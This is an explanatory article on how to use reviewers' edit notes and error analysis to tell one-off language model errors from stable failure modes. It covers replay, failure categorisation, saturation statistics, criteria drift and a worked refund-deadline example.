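# Using reviewers' edit notes to tell one-off errors from stable failures in language model output

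## What a reviewer's correction can and cannot show

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Hospitals, translation agencies, newsrooms and software firms use such programs to write first drafts, and people correct the drafts before anyone relies on them. Every correction leaves an edit, which is a difference between the draft and the final text. Some also come with an edit note, in which the reviewer explains what was wrong or why the text had to change. Over months, the edits and notes grow into a long record of the model's apparent faults. The obvious use for that record is to decide what to fix, which requires knowing which faults will recur.

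*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares notes drafted by an AI tool that listens to medical consultations with the versions clinicians finished. The notes came from 200 consultations at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 29 had edits to certainty, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to" when giving the cause of a condition. These edits may mean that the model overstates causes, but the researchers had only the two texts, with no recording of the consultation and no explanation from the clinician. They acknowledge that they cannot determine why anyone made a given edit, and they did not check whether the draft or the correction was medically right.

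### How a draft comes about

A draft depends on the model, the prompt, the input and chance. The prompt here means the instructions that go with every request, including the template, the examples, and the rules about tone and length. The input is whatever is new in each case, such as the transcript of one consultation.

Given these, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the software then chooses a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how readily it chooses a token other than the most probable one. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose that, where the draft states the cause, the model gives "due" a probability of 0.7 and "likely" a probability of 0.2. Ten drafts of the same consultation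 would then contain about seven blunt statements and two hedged ones, but the clinician sees only one of those drafts.

Output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software should always take the most probable token. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 matched only after the lab used software whose arithmetic did not depend on how the server batched requests. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such hardware-level disturbances have little effect when the model is almost certain of a token, but a large effect when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Variation is normal at higher temperatures. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts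 20 or 30 times on two small models and found that almost every run at a temperature of 0.7 produced new wording.

A model can change its wording without making new errors. In each experiment in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code, all of them correct.

### Four sources of a correction

The clinician's added "likely" could have come from any of four places.

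The model may tend to state causes too firmly under this prompt. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians, one of whom complained of saying "possibly this" aloud and getting a draft that made it definitive. If that happens in many consultations, better instructions might fix it.

The blunt wording may instead have been chance, and a second run would have produced a hedged version. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about disconnection many times, and the model responded differently on nearly every sample. They also report that resampling often fixes a failure.

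A third possibility is that the input was faulty or incomplete. The clinician may have said "likely" and the microphone missed it, or may have thought it and never said it. The interviewed clinicians described worse cases. In one, the tool confused the speakers, and the note recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. Several clinicians had learned to name a body part aloud when a patient only pointed at it, since a drafting model cannot be expected to recover a gesture from a transcript.

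Finally, a correction may reflect the reviewer rather than a fault in the draft. One clinician told Guo and colleagues that in an assessment "we have to say 'likely due to,' because there are always other possibilities". A clinician following that rule would make the edit even if the draft had reported the conversation faithfully. A preferential edit is a change to an acceptable draft that the reviewer would have worded differently. Reviewers also make mistakes, and their standards change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a model's output on extracting names from text. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay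 consistent with earlier grades. This kind of variation, which comes from the reviewers and would occur even if the drafts never changed, is reviewer noise.

An error total does not show where the errors came from. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which had language models score classroom transcripts, points out that the same overall error can result from a poor choice of model or prompt, from a bias that many models share, or from transcripts that are hard to score. To separate these causes, the study had every model score every transcript on every rubric item, using every family of prompts. An ordinary edit log lacks these comparisons, because each input typically went through one model once, with one prompt, and one person corrected the result.

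### Three meanings of "it keeps happening"

When reviewers say an error keeps happening, they may mean that it recurs on the same input, appears across similar inputs, or persists over time. Any of these can be true without the others.

Software offers the clearest evidence of whether an error recurs on the same input, because a program can check for the error. Models that write code sometimes generate instructions to install a package (ready-made software from a public registry) that does not exist. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that Joe Spracklen and his colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. Of the invented packages, 43% appeared in all ten reruns. Rerunning an input is called replay, and for those packages it rules out a one-off error. The models date from 2023 and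 2024, so the figure may not hold for current models.

A model can also fail repeatedly on the same input without producing the same wrong text. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) compared two models, LLaDA and Dream, on 347 prompts that led both to invent things, with three runs per prompt. LLaDA mostly repeated a single answer on 69.8% of the prompts; Dream did so on 19.1% and gave varied answers on 63.7%. A reviewer would soon recognise LLaDA's repeated falsehoods, but Dream's errors would look like unrelated slips, even though the same prompts cause both models to fail.

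Whether a failure recurs across similar inputs depends on which inputs count as similar. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models coding requests that no one could honestly fulfil as stated. The models made something up on 42% of prompts that involved impossible efficiency claims, the limits of machine learning or security myths, on 14% of those with a misspelled real package name, and on 5% of those that altered a classic problem. An average over all these prompts describes none of the groups well, so to be useful, a failure rate has to be reported with the kind of input it applies to.

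The distinction between these two senses matters in practice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that two agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) can have the same accuracy even if one fails predictably on specific tasks and the other fails at random. They therefore run each task several times, compute a consistency score, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over the tasks. Suppose two agents are both right 90% of the time. If the first always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always completes the rest, it scores 1. If the second fails one run in ten on every task, it scores 0.64. An organisation that can identify the tasks the first agent fails can avoid giving it those tasks, but this would not work for the second agent, which may fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues separately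 measure robustness, which is whether an agent still succeeds when the same request is reworded.

Showing that a failure persists over time requires evidence from different dates. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the prompts of Spracklen's team to five newer models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. In 2024, the rate was 3.59% for the best commercial model and 5.2% for the commercial average, so the problem persisted in newer models. However, the rates in 2024 were higher for the programming language JavaScript than for Python, while in 2026 every model did worse on Python. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, which is enough to estimate a rate across inputs but not to show whether an error recurs on the same input.

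### One error and a rate of one per cent

An error is a one-off if it does not recur at a detectable rate when the same or similar inputs are run again. A single incident cannot establish this. Suppose a tool consistently swaps left and right in 1% of the notes where the side matters. Among 100 such notes, there is a 37% chance of exactly one swap, a 37% chance of none, and a 26% chance of two or more. A reviewer who sees one swap in 100 notes and dismisses it as a one-off may therefore be looking at a stable failure. Rerunning the note provides little further evidence, because even if that note had a 1% chance of a swap on each run, ten reruns would all be correct about 90% of the time. At 20,000 such notes a year, a 1% failure rate would produce about 200 wrong notes.

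A stable failure mode is a describable kind of error that recurs at a roughly predictable rate on a describable kind of input, as long as the model, prompt and workflow stay the same. Only the rate has to be stable, so individual outputs can still vary a good deal at random. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. Overall success stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for ten of the requirements.

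Errors that vary from run to run, then, can still matter. Hägele and colleagues take at least 30 samples per question and split a model's error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes (error = bias² + variance). Their measure of "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) shows how easily this fraction misleads. A model that answers every question correctly eight times in nine gets the maximum score of 1, since all of its error is variation, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores only 0.125. The fraction does not measure how much error there is. The model with the maximum score still gets every question wrong about 11% of the time, and if its wrong answers are of one describable kind, a reviewer should treat them as a stable failure mode.

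### Why counts of corrections mislead

The 29 edits to certainty in the Irvine notes make up 4.1% of the edited passages, but this is not the rate at which drafts overstate certainty. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and they counted passages that had changed. To estimate how often the tool overstates a cause, one would need to know how many drafts state a cause, including those that clinicians left alone.

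The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Of the five models that Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned, 5.02%, but the lowest rate per response, 2.15%. The rankings differ mainly because the model declined, or returned no usable code, on 31.5% of the prompts, and responses without code contain no packages.

Some errors also go uncorrected. Nearly half of the fabrications in *Refusing the Impossible* would have made the program fail on installation, import or compilation, where any developer would notice. Another 43% would have compiled and run, leaving a false claim as the only sign of the error. A wrong detail in an otherwise plausible clinical note is similarly hard for later readers to detect. A hurried reviewer may also fix an error without writing a note, so the error appears in the edits but not in the notes.

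Leaving aside notes on text that was already right, the expected number of notes about an error is roughly

opportunities × error rate × share of errors caught × share of those that get a note.

Suppose an error occurs in 4% of 1,000 opportunities, and reviewers catch half of the cases and comment on half of those. They will write ten notes. They will also write ten notes about an error that occurs in 1% of 1,000 opportunities if they catch and comment on every case. The two errors appear equally often in the log, even though the first is four times as common.

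False alarms make the error count too high. An earlier version of Churilov's study listed 127 package names that all five models had supposedly invented. On a second check, 26 turned out to have come from correct code, in which the import name differs from the package name.

### What an organisation can do about it

There are five broad responses to a correction that recurs, and each goes wrong in its own way if the diagnosis is mistaken.

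The option that takes the least work is to leave the error alone and monitor it, perhaps with a control chart that signals when the error rate changes. This is sensible for chance errors with small consequences. If the failure is stable, reviewers have to keep correcting it in new drafts, and the cases they miss reach readers.

Repairing the input means better microphones, reliable speaker labels or access to the patient's chart. None of this helps if the model had the right information and misused it, and after paying for these changes, everyone may think the problem is solved.

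A prompt redesign changes the standing instructions, template or examples for every future draft, so a wrong diagnosis affects them all. Suppose a few clinicians habitually hedge, and the hospital responds to their edits by telling the tool to hedge all causes. Their colleagues must then delete "likely" from notes on fractures that plainly resulted from a fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers make suitably qualified language the default, but the edits alone cannot support this, since the study did not establish whether the original wording was wrong. If the error was due to chance, people will credit the new prompt with a drop in errors that would have happened anyway. A chance error can also lead people to reject a good prompt. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to writing prompts generalised from single failures and threw out potentially good prompts.

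An automatic check, such as looking up each package name in the registry before anyone installs it, works whether the model tends to make the error or made it by chance. The check requires a criterion that a program can test, and a bad criterion causes the same mistake on every draft. When Churilov replaced outdated package lists with live queries and stopped counting correct import names as errors, every model's measured error rate fell by about a fifth.

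Restriction limits what the model may be used for, or which of its outputs may be released. Restricting a model because of a run of bad luck or one strict reviewer means losing a tool that worked. But if a failure is stable and dangerous, leaving the model unrestricted means relying on reviewers, who are known to miss errors, to catch it. The amount of evidence needed before restricting a model therefore depends on how much harm the errors do as well as how often they occur. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. A hospital might reasonably accept a missing "likely" in 1% of its notes, but stop using the same tool for medication lists if it got 1% of the doses wrong.

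## Sorting free-text notes into kinds of failure

Reviewers' notes have to be grouped by the error they describe before anyone can tell whether an error recurs. One clinician writes "patient only said maybe" beside a draft, a colleague writes "too definite", and a third rewrites the sentence and writes "wrong". All three may be describing the same error, or the third may have been correcting a date.

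Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar teach engineers and product managers to sort notes into kinds of failure as part of a procedure they call error analysis. (Shankar also led the study in which nine practitioners graded a model's extraction of names.) In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), they describe the procedure as a cycle: collect records, write open-ended notes on them, group the notes into categories, count how often each category occurs, and continue until further records reveal nothing new. In a longer guide, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), they warn that their advice is opinion about what works in most cases.

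### Writing the notes

The record to read is called a trace, and it covers everything about one request, including whatever the system looked up before answering. For a clinical drafting tool, the trace would consist of the transcript, the prompt, the draft and the clinician's final text.

The reader goes through these records and notes in free text whatever is wrong with each. Husain and Shankar call this open coding, a term from qualitative research, where people label interview passages before they have a list of labels to choose from. Working without a list matters because a list drawn up beforehand is limited to the errors people expect. For the same reason, Husain and Shankar advise against writing automatic checks for errors nobody has seen yet. They also prefer pass or fail to a score from 1 to 5, because annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 and choose the middle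 of the scale when unsure.

Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each record, since an early mistake often causes the later ones. This works for a customer-service agent that looks up the wrong account and then gets everything about the account wrong. It works less well for a drafted document, where the first mistake may not have caused the second. Suppose 10% of drafts give a wrong dose in the closing plan, 40% overstate a cause earlier on, and the two errors are independent. A reader who stops at the first failure will record the wrong dose in only 6% of drafts. Husain and Shankar also allow tagging every independent failure when time permits, which is the better choice for corrected drafts.

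Reviewers who write edit notes have done only part of the open coding. In Husain and Shankar's process, the reader also goes through records that nobody complained about, and so can find errors that reviewers let pass.

### From notes to categories

Grouping the notes is called axial coding, and Husain and Shankar consider it the most important step. Grouping is difficult because notes can be alike in several ways. Here are five invented notes on clinical drafts, grouped by subject and then by what went wrong.

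| Note | By subject | By what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "She said the ankle might be from running. Draft says it is." | Joints | Certainty added |
| "Diagnosis isn't settled yet." | Diagnosis | Certainty added |
| "He stopped ibuprofen in March." | Medication | Past fact given as current |
| "Leaves out that she declined the statin." | Medication | Omission |
| "Wordy." | Style | Unclear |

Grouping by subject puts the ibuprofen and statin notes in one medication category, but no single change would fix both. The ibuprofen note points to a problem with tense and dates, while the statin note points to something not requested in the template. Grouping by subject also separates the two notes about certainty, which probably have the same fix. "Wordy" does not belong in any category yet. It may be a preferential edit, and a second reader could not apply the category until someone writes down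 how long is too long.

A usable definition also has to identify the drafts in which the error could have occurred. For "certainty added", those are the drafts that state a cause or a diagnosis.

### When to stop reading

In July 2025, Husain and Shankar recommended that a person review at least 100 traces. In their September 2026 revision, a software agent first clusters the records and picks a varied starting sample, and a person annotates at least 30 of them. The agent then searches the remaining records for likely instances of the failures the person described, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar still suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied records as a guide, but nobody has to read all of them in order. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) had presented a similar tool by Shankar in June.

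Both versions end at what qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation, the point where reading more records turns up no new kinds of failure. Saturation is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a rare failure may not appear in the records read so far. If a failure appears in a share *r* of records, the chance that *n* randomly chosen records contain no case of it is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

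| Share of records with the failure | Missing from 20 | Missing from 30 | Missing from 100 | Missing from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 2% | 67% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A reader who stops after 20 records in a row without a surprise therefore has a 36% chance of having missed a failure that affects one draft in 20. A failure that affects 2% of drafts is more likely than not to be absent from 30 records, but will usually appear in 100. However, an application seldom has just one rare failure. If it has ten, each affecting 2% of drafts and independent of the others, the chance that 100 records include all ten is only 24%.

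Readers are often more likely to miss a failure than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, they may not notice every error. Someone who catches half the cases of a 2% failure is as likely to miss it entirely as a perfect reader facing a 1% failure. Second, the table's rates are shares of all records, so a failure can be common where it is possible and still have a low rate. Suppose only a fifth of clinical drafts mention a side of the body, and the tool gets the side wrong in a tenth of those. That is a serious fault, but it affects only 2% of drafts, and a random sample of 100 drafts will contain no examples of it 13% of the time.

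Counting the categories that have appeared exactly once is a better test of whether the list is complete than waiting for a stretch with no new ones. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the chance that the next draft will show a new kind of failure is roughly the number of categories seen exactly once divided by the number of drafts read. If 100 random drafts have produced fourteen categories and six of them contain a single case, about 6% of further drafts should show something not yet on the list. The estimate works best when each draft is assigned one category, so it is only a rough guide when a draft is assigned several.

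These figures assume random draws, which the 2026 procedure does not use. An agent that spreads the first 30 records across different kinds of input may well find unusual failures sooner than random sampling would. It may also do worse if a failure occurs mainly in the ordinary consultations that a varied sample underrepresents. No general formula predicts how the two methods will compare. It seems clear that the later stage provides little evidence of saturation, because the agent is then looking for more cases of failures already described and will tend to find those.

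### What a targeted sample can count

Reading drafts at random is a slow way to find faulty ones when most are fine. Husain and Shankar list several faster ways: reading the longest and shortest outputs, starting with records that users complained about, or sampling separately from each type of user or request. These methods are good for finding kinds of failure, but they can't by themselves show how often each kind occurs.

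Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts name the wrong side of the body. A reader finds one case in the first 30 records and describes it, and the agent returns 70 more records that look similar, 35 of which have the error. The pool of 100 now contains 36 cases, but the error rate across all the drafts is still 2%. The 36% measures how well the agent searches, and a better agent would raise it.

Sampling by type of request also distorts the count, but this can be corrected. Suppose telephone consultations make up a tenth of the total, and a reader samples 50 drafts from them and 50 from in-person visits. She finds the error in ten of the telephone drafts and one of the others, a raw rate of 11%. Weighting each group by its true share gives 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. She can do this because she knows how likely each draft was to be sampled. That probability is unknown for drafts the agent picked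 because they resembled others, so once the categories exist, estimating their rates requires a new sample with known selection probabilities.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) offers two useful measures for a group of inputs. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the group divided by the number of right ones. A tally of notes can at best give something like coverage, since it contains no right outputs, but someone deciding on a restriction would want to know the error ratio.

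A model's weak spots can account for a minority of its errors. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one tests, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of the problems wrong. Excluding one skill on which accuracy was zero, GPT-4o had one such skill, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6%. Keeping both models away from these skills would therefore have left most of their errors in place, spread across skills on which the models were usually right.

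### Standards that move while people grade

Using a count also means assuming that the reader applied the same standard from the first record to the last. Shankar and colleagues tested a tool whose design more or less assumed stable standards, and found that people do not apply the same standard throughout.

The tool, EvalGen, helps people write automatic checks for a prompt's outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit or delete. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as computer code and some as instructions to another model. While these run, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with the marks. In a trial without outside users, EvalGen chose checks using 16 graded outputs. For product descriptions, the chosen checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed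 39% of the good ones. For medical transcripts, they caught a third of the bad outputs.

The nine practitioners joined the study through a Twitter post, and all had built products on language models. They had up to 40 minutes to work with 100 tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted up to three well-known names from each tweet. Most participants let the tool suggest criteria before grading anything. One later thought everybody should have to look at 20 examples first.

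Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output. These five, including the two who had relaxed their rule about proper nouns, also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#justdoit" and sometimes gave the name without the symbol, and began to wonder what the rule should have been. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, meaning that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading.

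Nine volunteers doing someone else's task for under an hour cannot show how common drift is, and specialists with a written professional standard may drift less. But the finding fits earlier research on teachers, who revise their marking schemes as they see which mistakes students make, and reviewers of drafts probably do the same.

Drift in a reader's criteria is a serious problem for an edit log because it can look exactly like a change in the model. Suppose a reader starts by noting every cause stated without a hedge and finds ten in the first 50 drafts. She then decides that a firm statement is fine if the clinician spoke firmly, and notes only three in the next 50. The recorded rate has dropped from 20% to 6%, though the tool hasn't changed. If someone had also changed the prompt at draft 51, people would attribute the drop to the new prompt.

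Adding a category partway through a review can make that kind of failure look rarer than it is. If the reader first recognises a failure at draft 61 and finds four cases by draft 100, she can't report the rate as four in 100, because she wasn't looking for it in the first 60 drafts.

In both cases, someone has to apply the definitions to the early records again once they have stopped changing, and only the results of that second pass should be counted. This requires the draft and its input, because the old note may lack a fact that the new definition depends on. For example, the note "too definite" doesn't show how firmly the clinician spoke. Shankar's newer tool, as Husain describes it, checks earlier records whenever a new pattern appears. Earlier records also need to be checked when the definition of an old pattern changes.

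Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle. Their participants adapted their criteria to what the model produced, so a new model or prompt could change them again, and more time might not have helped. If they are right, waiting for a final list won't work. It is more practical to fix a dated version of the definitions, recode every note under it, count, and leave further changes for the next round. Recoding makes the standard uniform, but it cannot show why the standard changed. Someone who relaxes a criterion while grading may have understood the task better, or may have got used to the model's mistakes.

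### Leaving the grouping to software

Reading everything twice takes a lot of work, so several research groups have tried to automate the sorting. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, had a language model do both kinds of coding. For each wrong answer, the model receives the question, any reference answer and any correct answers from other models. It lists what a right answer needs, checks the wrong one against the list, finds the first major error and writes a short label for it. A model then reads the labels in batches, proposes categories, revises them as it reads more, and finally assigns each label to the best-fitting category.

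They obtained 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models. The second most common was leaving out something the task required, which they say researchers have hardly discussed. They report no overlap between categories, although "incomplete reasoning" and "missing required element" look hard to distinguish in practice. Another weakness, for anyone looking for rare failures, is that every label has to go into some category, so a failure unlike any other will tend to end up in a familiar one.

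The alternative is to leave some failures unsorted. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a program that writes questions with checkable answers, puts them to a model, and tries variations wherever the model fails. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the model's answer differs from the correct one. An embedding model then converts the question and this description into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions. They include the description because questions alone would group failures by topic, which is the problem with the medication category in the table of invented notes.

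An algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups points that lie close together into clusters and labels the points in between as noise. A model writes a description of each cluster from its most typical failures, failures at its edge, and the nearest questions that the model under test got right, so that the description also shows where the failure stops.

Across five models, HDBSCAN labelled between 32% and 51% of the cases as noise. These percentages don't measure how many failures were one-off errors, because noise only means that a failure has few close neighbours in the collection, and it may still recur. For example, if a tool always misreads the name of a rare drug, but the drug has come up only once, the log contains a single note about it. HDBSCAN labels that note noise, even though a replay would reproduce the error on every run. A dense cluster isn't always a stable failure either, since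 it can come from a week with a broken microphone or from one reviewer's dislike of a phrase.

The clusters cannot show that failures are systematic either, because the mathematical argument by Huang and colleagues assumes that failures are not isolated chance events and that a model that fails on one question is also liable to fail on similar ones. The program's variations test this assumption to some extent, which an edit log cannot do, but the model answers each question only once in the procedure Huang and colleagues describe.

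The clusters also depend on the settings used. Huang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size and a related setting, then took pairs of failures that had shared a cluster under at least one combination. On average, such a pair shared a cluster under 55% to 82% of the combinations, depending on the model. The researchers regard the clusters as stable, but someone planning to redesign a prompt around a single cluster might see the same figures as a reason to try several settings first. Human judges did find the clusters coherent. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the one from the other cluster 93% of the time.

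### How much depends on the wording of a note

The software can only group what the notes express. This limit also applied to *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), which studied how models go wrong when they reason from a supplied text. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, wrote free-form criticisms of more than 30,000 faulty steps, and HDBSCAN sorted the criticisms into 138 clusters, leaving 14% as noise. Pham, Le and Luu set the minimum cluster size at 50, so a kind of failure with 40 cases could not have formed a cluster, however alike the cases were.

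One cluster of 10,700 criticisms contained nearly all the errors of logic, because their descriptions were generic, such as "the conclusion does not follow". The researchers ran the process again on these steps with a prompt that asked for the form of the premises, the operation attempted and the pattern of the error. This produced 53 clusters, which they merged into four categories, including reversing a condition and claiming more than the premises support. The process also separated similar errors. Mix-ups about family relationships and mix-ups about places formed separate clusters because the vocabulary differed, and people had to merge them by hand.

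Human notes are usually shorter than these. Automatic grouping will put "wrong", "fix" and "no" together whatever they refer to, so the most effective way to improve it may be to ask reviewers to write one sentence saying what the draft stated and what the source supports.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether their eight final categories merely reflected one model's way of describing errors. They had a model from a different family, Gemma-4-31B, criticise the same steps, and assigned each criticism to the nearest of the original clusters. The shares of the four categories for mishandled evidence changed by at most three percentage points, but among the errors of logic, reversed reasoning fell from 25.7% to 13.3%. This check could not have found a new category, since every criticism had to go to an existing cluster, so they repeated the process from scratch with Gemma and got the same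 eight categories.

The agreement on categories is good evidence that they are not one model's invention, but people did the final merging in both runs and had room for judgement. They put a cluster named "Invalid Logical Leaps" under unsupported claims in the first run, and one named "Invalid Logical Leap" under overreaching claims in the second. The two clusters may have contained different errors, though this isn't clear from their names. For someone with an edit log, the drop in reversed reasoning matters more than the agreement, because two models can find the same kinds of failure and still differ by a factor of two on how common one of them is. A ranking of problems by frequency may therefore depend on which model did the sorting.

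Stringham and colleagues ran a stricter test. They already knew which skills and subjects each model was weak on, and they checked whether automatic methods could rediscover those weaknesses from the wrong answers. A method that simply showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common came close to finding them, but an earlier, more elaborate method that clustered embeddings and then described each cluster did not. With either method, someone should read a sample of the original notes before acting on a category that software proposed.

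### One expert or several coders

Husain and Shankar want a single specialist who understands the users, a "benevolent dictator", to make the judgements. There are good reasons for this. One person can finish in an afternoon what a committee would argue over for weeks, and while the notes are still open-ended, there are no categories to agree on yet. Splitting the reading among several people would also make each of them less likely to notice that two odd remarks describe the same problem.

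The drawback of relying on one expert is that nobody can tell the expert's taste from a fault in the model, and replay does not help. For example, two practitioners who used EvalGen disagreed about a prompt that told the model not to extract hashtags as names. One thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the output should not mention Nike at all. The other wanted Nike in the output, without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and matched the second person's grades but not the first's. If the first person had been the only coder, every "Nike" taken from a hashtag would have been recorded as a failure. It might have recurred on every rerun and been mistaken for a stable failure mode. The actual fault was an ambiguous instruction, which came to light only because a second person read it differently.

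It is sensible for one expert to write the open notes and the definitions, and for a second person to code a sample of the same drafts using only the written definitions. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck. Their disagreements are worth reading one by one. Identifying the kind of error is harder than spotting that there is one. When three models labelled reasoning steps for Pham and colleagues, all three agreed on whether a step was faulty in 79% of cases, and on the category in 62%. If two coders agree that a draft is wrong but put it in different categories, the definitions probably overlap. If they disagree on whether it is wrong at all, the organisation has to decide what counts as an error before it attributes the problem to the model.

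Many people write the notes in an edit log, but one person groups them, so it is important to keep the reviewer's name attached to each note. If 30 of the 40 notes under "certainty added" come from one of eight clinicians, and she reviewed about as many drafts as the others, the category may describe her habits better than the tool's. Or she may be the only one who checks for added certainty. Swapping some drafts between her and a colleague would do much to show which explanation is right.

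## A worked example: testing the patterns in a log of 600 reviewed drafts

The log in this example is invented, with numbers small enough to check by hand. An online shop uses a language model to draft replies to customers, and five reviewers correct the drafts before the shop sends them. Over six weeks the model writes 600 drafts, 100 a week. The software randomly assigns 120 drafts to each reviewer and requires a note with every correction. After the shop sorts the notes using fixed definitions, four groups stand out.

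| What the notes report | Notes | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| "Too formal" | 24 | 21 come from one reviewer |
| Wrong refund deadline | 18 | All reviewers and all weeks, only in replies about refunds |
| Wrong customer name | 7 | All in week 4 |
| Invented phone number | 1 | One reply in week 2 |

Going by the counts, a manager would start with the tone and leave the phone number until last.

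### The refund deadline

The shop accepts returns of full-price goods for 30 days and of sale goods for 14. Eighteen of the 600 drafts gave the wrong deadline. Since 510 drafts weren't about refunds and contained no deadline, the useful error rate is 20% of the 90 refund drafts, rather than 3% of all drafts.

Another 90 refund drafts would probably not contain exactly 18 errors. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the underlying rate, calculated by a method whose ranges include the true value in about 95% of samples. The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of opportunities. It gives 12% to 28%. The Wilson interval uses a longer formula, with *z* = 1.96:

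(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives 13% to 29%.

The two methods nearly agree here, but they differ more when errors are rare. For one error in 150 drafts, the textbook interval runs from −0.6% to 2.0%, although an error rate can't be negative. For no errors, the interval has zero width, as if ten clean drafts proved that a failure never happens. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) objects to the textbook method for these reasons and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula only when samples are large.) *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real evaluations. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian one did best for yes-or-no outcomes, and the paper chose Wilson.

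Each reviewer wrote three or four of the 18 notes, and every week had some, so neither a strict reviewer nor a bad week explains them. We can't tell from the interval whether every refund request carries the same risk or the errors occur only on particular requests.

### Replaying the flagged requests

To find out, the team runs ten of the 18 flagged requests 20 times each, with the same model version, prompt and settings as before. Any wrong deadline counts as a repeat, however the model words it, because looking for identical text would miss many repeats. On 181 of the prompts in *The Detectability Gap*, the model LLaDA repeatedly gave the same wrong answer in 96.7% of cases, but used the same words in only 33.7%.

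If the tool looks up a policy page before it drafts, the replay has to include that lookup. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave older, small models the same multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms. Adding a document search made more answers reliably right, but it also turned some consistent errors into inconsistent ones, because rewording a question changed which document the search returned.

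The wrong deadline appears again in 124 of the 200 runs, or 62%. This rate is probably higher than the rate across all refund drafts, because the team chose requests that had already produced the error, and requests that usually produce it are more likely to have been flagged than those that seldom do.

Suppose that nine of the 90 requests always lead to a wrong deadline, and each of the other 81 does so one time in nine. That produces about 18 errors, nine from each group. When the 18 flagged requests are replayed, those from the first group fail every time and those from the second fail one time in nine, so about 56% of the replays fail, compared with 20% of runs overall. In general, if *p* is each request's own risk, the expected replay rate on flagged requests is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The rate would be near 20% if every request had the same 20% risk, and 100%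 if the request alone determined whether the error occurred.

Selecting good results has the opposite effect, since a task that a model happened to pass is likely to look worse when rerun. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, therefore subtract the recorded score from the average of five repeats. A negative result means the recorded score overstated the model's performance. Across five agent configurations and 108 professional tasks, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over the five runs.

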